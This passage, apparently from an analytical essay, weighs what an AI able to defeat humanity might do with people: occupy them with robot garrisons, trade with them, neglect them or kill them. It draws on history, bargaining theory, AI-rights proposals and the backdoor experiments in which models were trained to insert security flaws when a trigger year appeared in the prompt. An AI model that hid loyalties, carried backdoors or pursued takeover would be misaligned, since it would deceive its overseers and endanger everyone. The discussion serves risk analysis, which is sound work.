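Loyalty is a more serious problem because a machine army could change sides all at once. *AI-Enabled Coups* says that most military AI might come from a single developer and reuse the same software, so an attacker could take control of most of the robots by exploiting a few flaws. Human armies rarely change sides so completely. When much of the Bengal army mutinied in 1857, most of the soldiers in Britain's other two Indian armies stayed loyal, and recruits from Punjab helped put down the revolt. A ruler could reduce the risk by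 buying robots of several designs, but would then have to trust more suppliers.

Experiments have shown that an AI can hide a loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internals or training data, failed. Researchers planted the behavior in both cases, so the experiments don't show how often hidden aims would arise by accident or whether a much more capable system could hide them better.

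Even a small risk of losing control adds up over time. With a 1 percent chance each year of losing the whole garrison to a hacker or a hidden loyalty, a ruler has about a 37 percent chance of keeping it for a century. An even chance of lasting the thousand years that Caplan worries about would require a yearly risk below 0.07 percent. No large software system has a record that could demonstrate a risk that low, although a ruler that recovered from some of its failures could tolerate a higher one.

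Rival states or AIs would add to all these burdens. They could give a conquered population weapons, money and hacking tools that it couldn't produce itself, as outside powers have often done for insurgents. They would also force the ruler to use some of its robots for defense instead of as guards, much as Soviet troops in eastern Europe had to face NATO. A ruler of the whole world would avoid all this, unless its own system split into factions.

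### Trade, neglect or removal

An AI able to defeat humanity could govern people, trade with them, leave them alone or kill them. The cost of an occupation matters directly only if governing is the most attractive of these options. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies a standard theory of war to the option of trade. In this theory, war destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. How good a deal the weaker side gets depends on what the stronger side expects from a war.

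Adding the cost of occupation to the theory gives:

what the AI expects from war = p × (1 − h) − c

Here *p* is the AI's chance of winning, *h* is the share of its winnings that it would use up holding people afterwards, and *c* is what it would use up in fighting, as a share of everything the two sides could divide. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.05. If occupation would use up a tenth of the winnings, the AI expects 0.76 from fighting, so it should accept any deal that gives it more than that, and people could keep up to 24 percent. If machines cut the share used up by occupation to a hundredth, the AI expects 0.84 and people could keep about 16 percent. Making occupation easier would therefore weaken people's bargaining position even if no occupation took place.

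Goldstein thinks that such deals are especially likely to fail between humans and AI. The two sides may misjudge each other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. The AI's power may also grow so quickly that people can't rely on its promises. Suppose that the two sides are evenly matched this year and people would end up with 40 percent of everything if they fought now, but that by next year the AI will be strong enough to leave them at most 10 percent. Over ten years, people would get 4 years' worth of the total by fighting now. By waiting they would get at most 1.9, even if the AI let them keep everything in the first year. They would have reason to attack unless the AI could bind itself not to use its later strength.

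As a remedy, Peter Salib and Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems be given the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides would then gain from each year of trade and lose those gains by fighting. Matthew Barnett makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), arguing that an AI with no legal way to pursue its aims has less to lose by rebelling. He has also argued that people with very different values usually live under common laws because violence is expensive, and that AIs could do the same. Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work, so he has a commercial interest in a future where AIs do most of it.

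One weakness of Barnett's comparison is that no person is strong enough to defeat everyone else. His argument works best for an AI that has a real chance of losing, which would include one that still depends on human workers. Salib and Goldstein's remedy has the same limit, since a contract needs a court that can enforce it against the stronger side. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them once settlers wanted the land.

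People might also keep trading with an AI without earning enough to live on. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but economic theory doesn't guarantee the weaker one a wage that covers food. An acre of farmland can feed one or two people. The same acre covered with solar panels could produce roughly 40 kilowatts on average, enough to run about 30 of the AI chips in common use in 2024. An AI that could use the land might easily outbid the people who depend on it for food. Landowners could live on the rent, as long as the AI respected their ownership.

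The history of Southeast Asia provides better evidence about neglect. James Scott, who studied the Malaysian rice village, argues in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that the valley states left the hill peoples largely alone for centuries because the hills produced little that a tax collector could find and carry away. This changed after the Second World War, when roads, aircraft and telephones made the hills easier to reach. As control became cheaper, states began to govern people they had ignored, and cheap robots could have the same effect.

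An AI with no use for taxes would have only its own safety to consider. It might leave people alone once they had no weapons that could hurt it, but it would have to disarm them first and watch them afterwards, which is a light form of occupation. Even if it left them alone, people could die if it took the land, water and energy they depend on.

Occupation costs look least important when the alternative is killing the population. Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes killing everyone as well as enslaving or confining them. Killing everyone would replace the yearly cost of governing with a single cost. Machines that lowered the cost of patrols would probably lower the cost of killing too, so a low estimate for a machine garrison is not reassuring. Cotra notes that an AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone, because until then it would be killing people it depended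 on.

Colonial history partly supports the idea that rulers treat people according to whether they need them. Carvalho considers the destruction of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for his scenario. He cites an essay by the historian Patrick Wolfe, who argued that settlers who want land, and not the labor of the people living on it, tend to eliminate native society. In California, the Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870, through disease, hunger and killing by settlers and militias. In the Spanish colonies of Mexico and Peru, epidemics killed most of the population, but the colonizers lived off the tribute and labor of the survivors and kept many of their communities in place. These rulers had human motives, so the comparison is only suggestive.

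An AI might still prefer to keep people alive, perhaps because its developers partly succeeded in making it care about them, or because it thought they might be useful later. Whether it did so would then depend heavily on the cost of control. Even a weak preference would be enough if governing people took 0.23 percent of its output, as the middle estimate implies for an economy ten times the size of today's, but the preference would have to be very strong if governing them took 38 percent, as in the high estimate.
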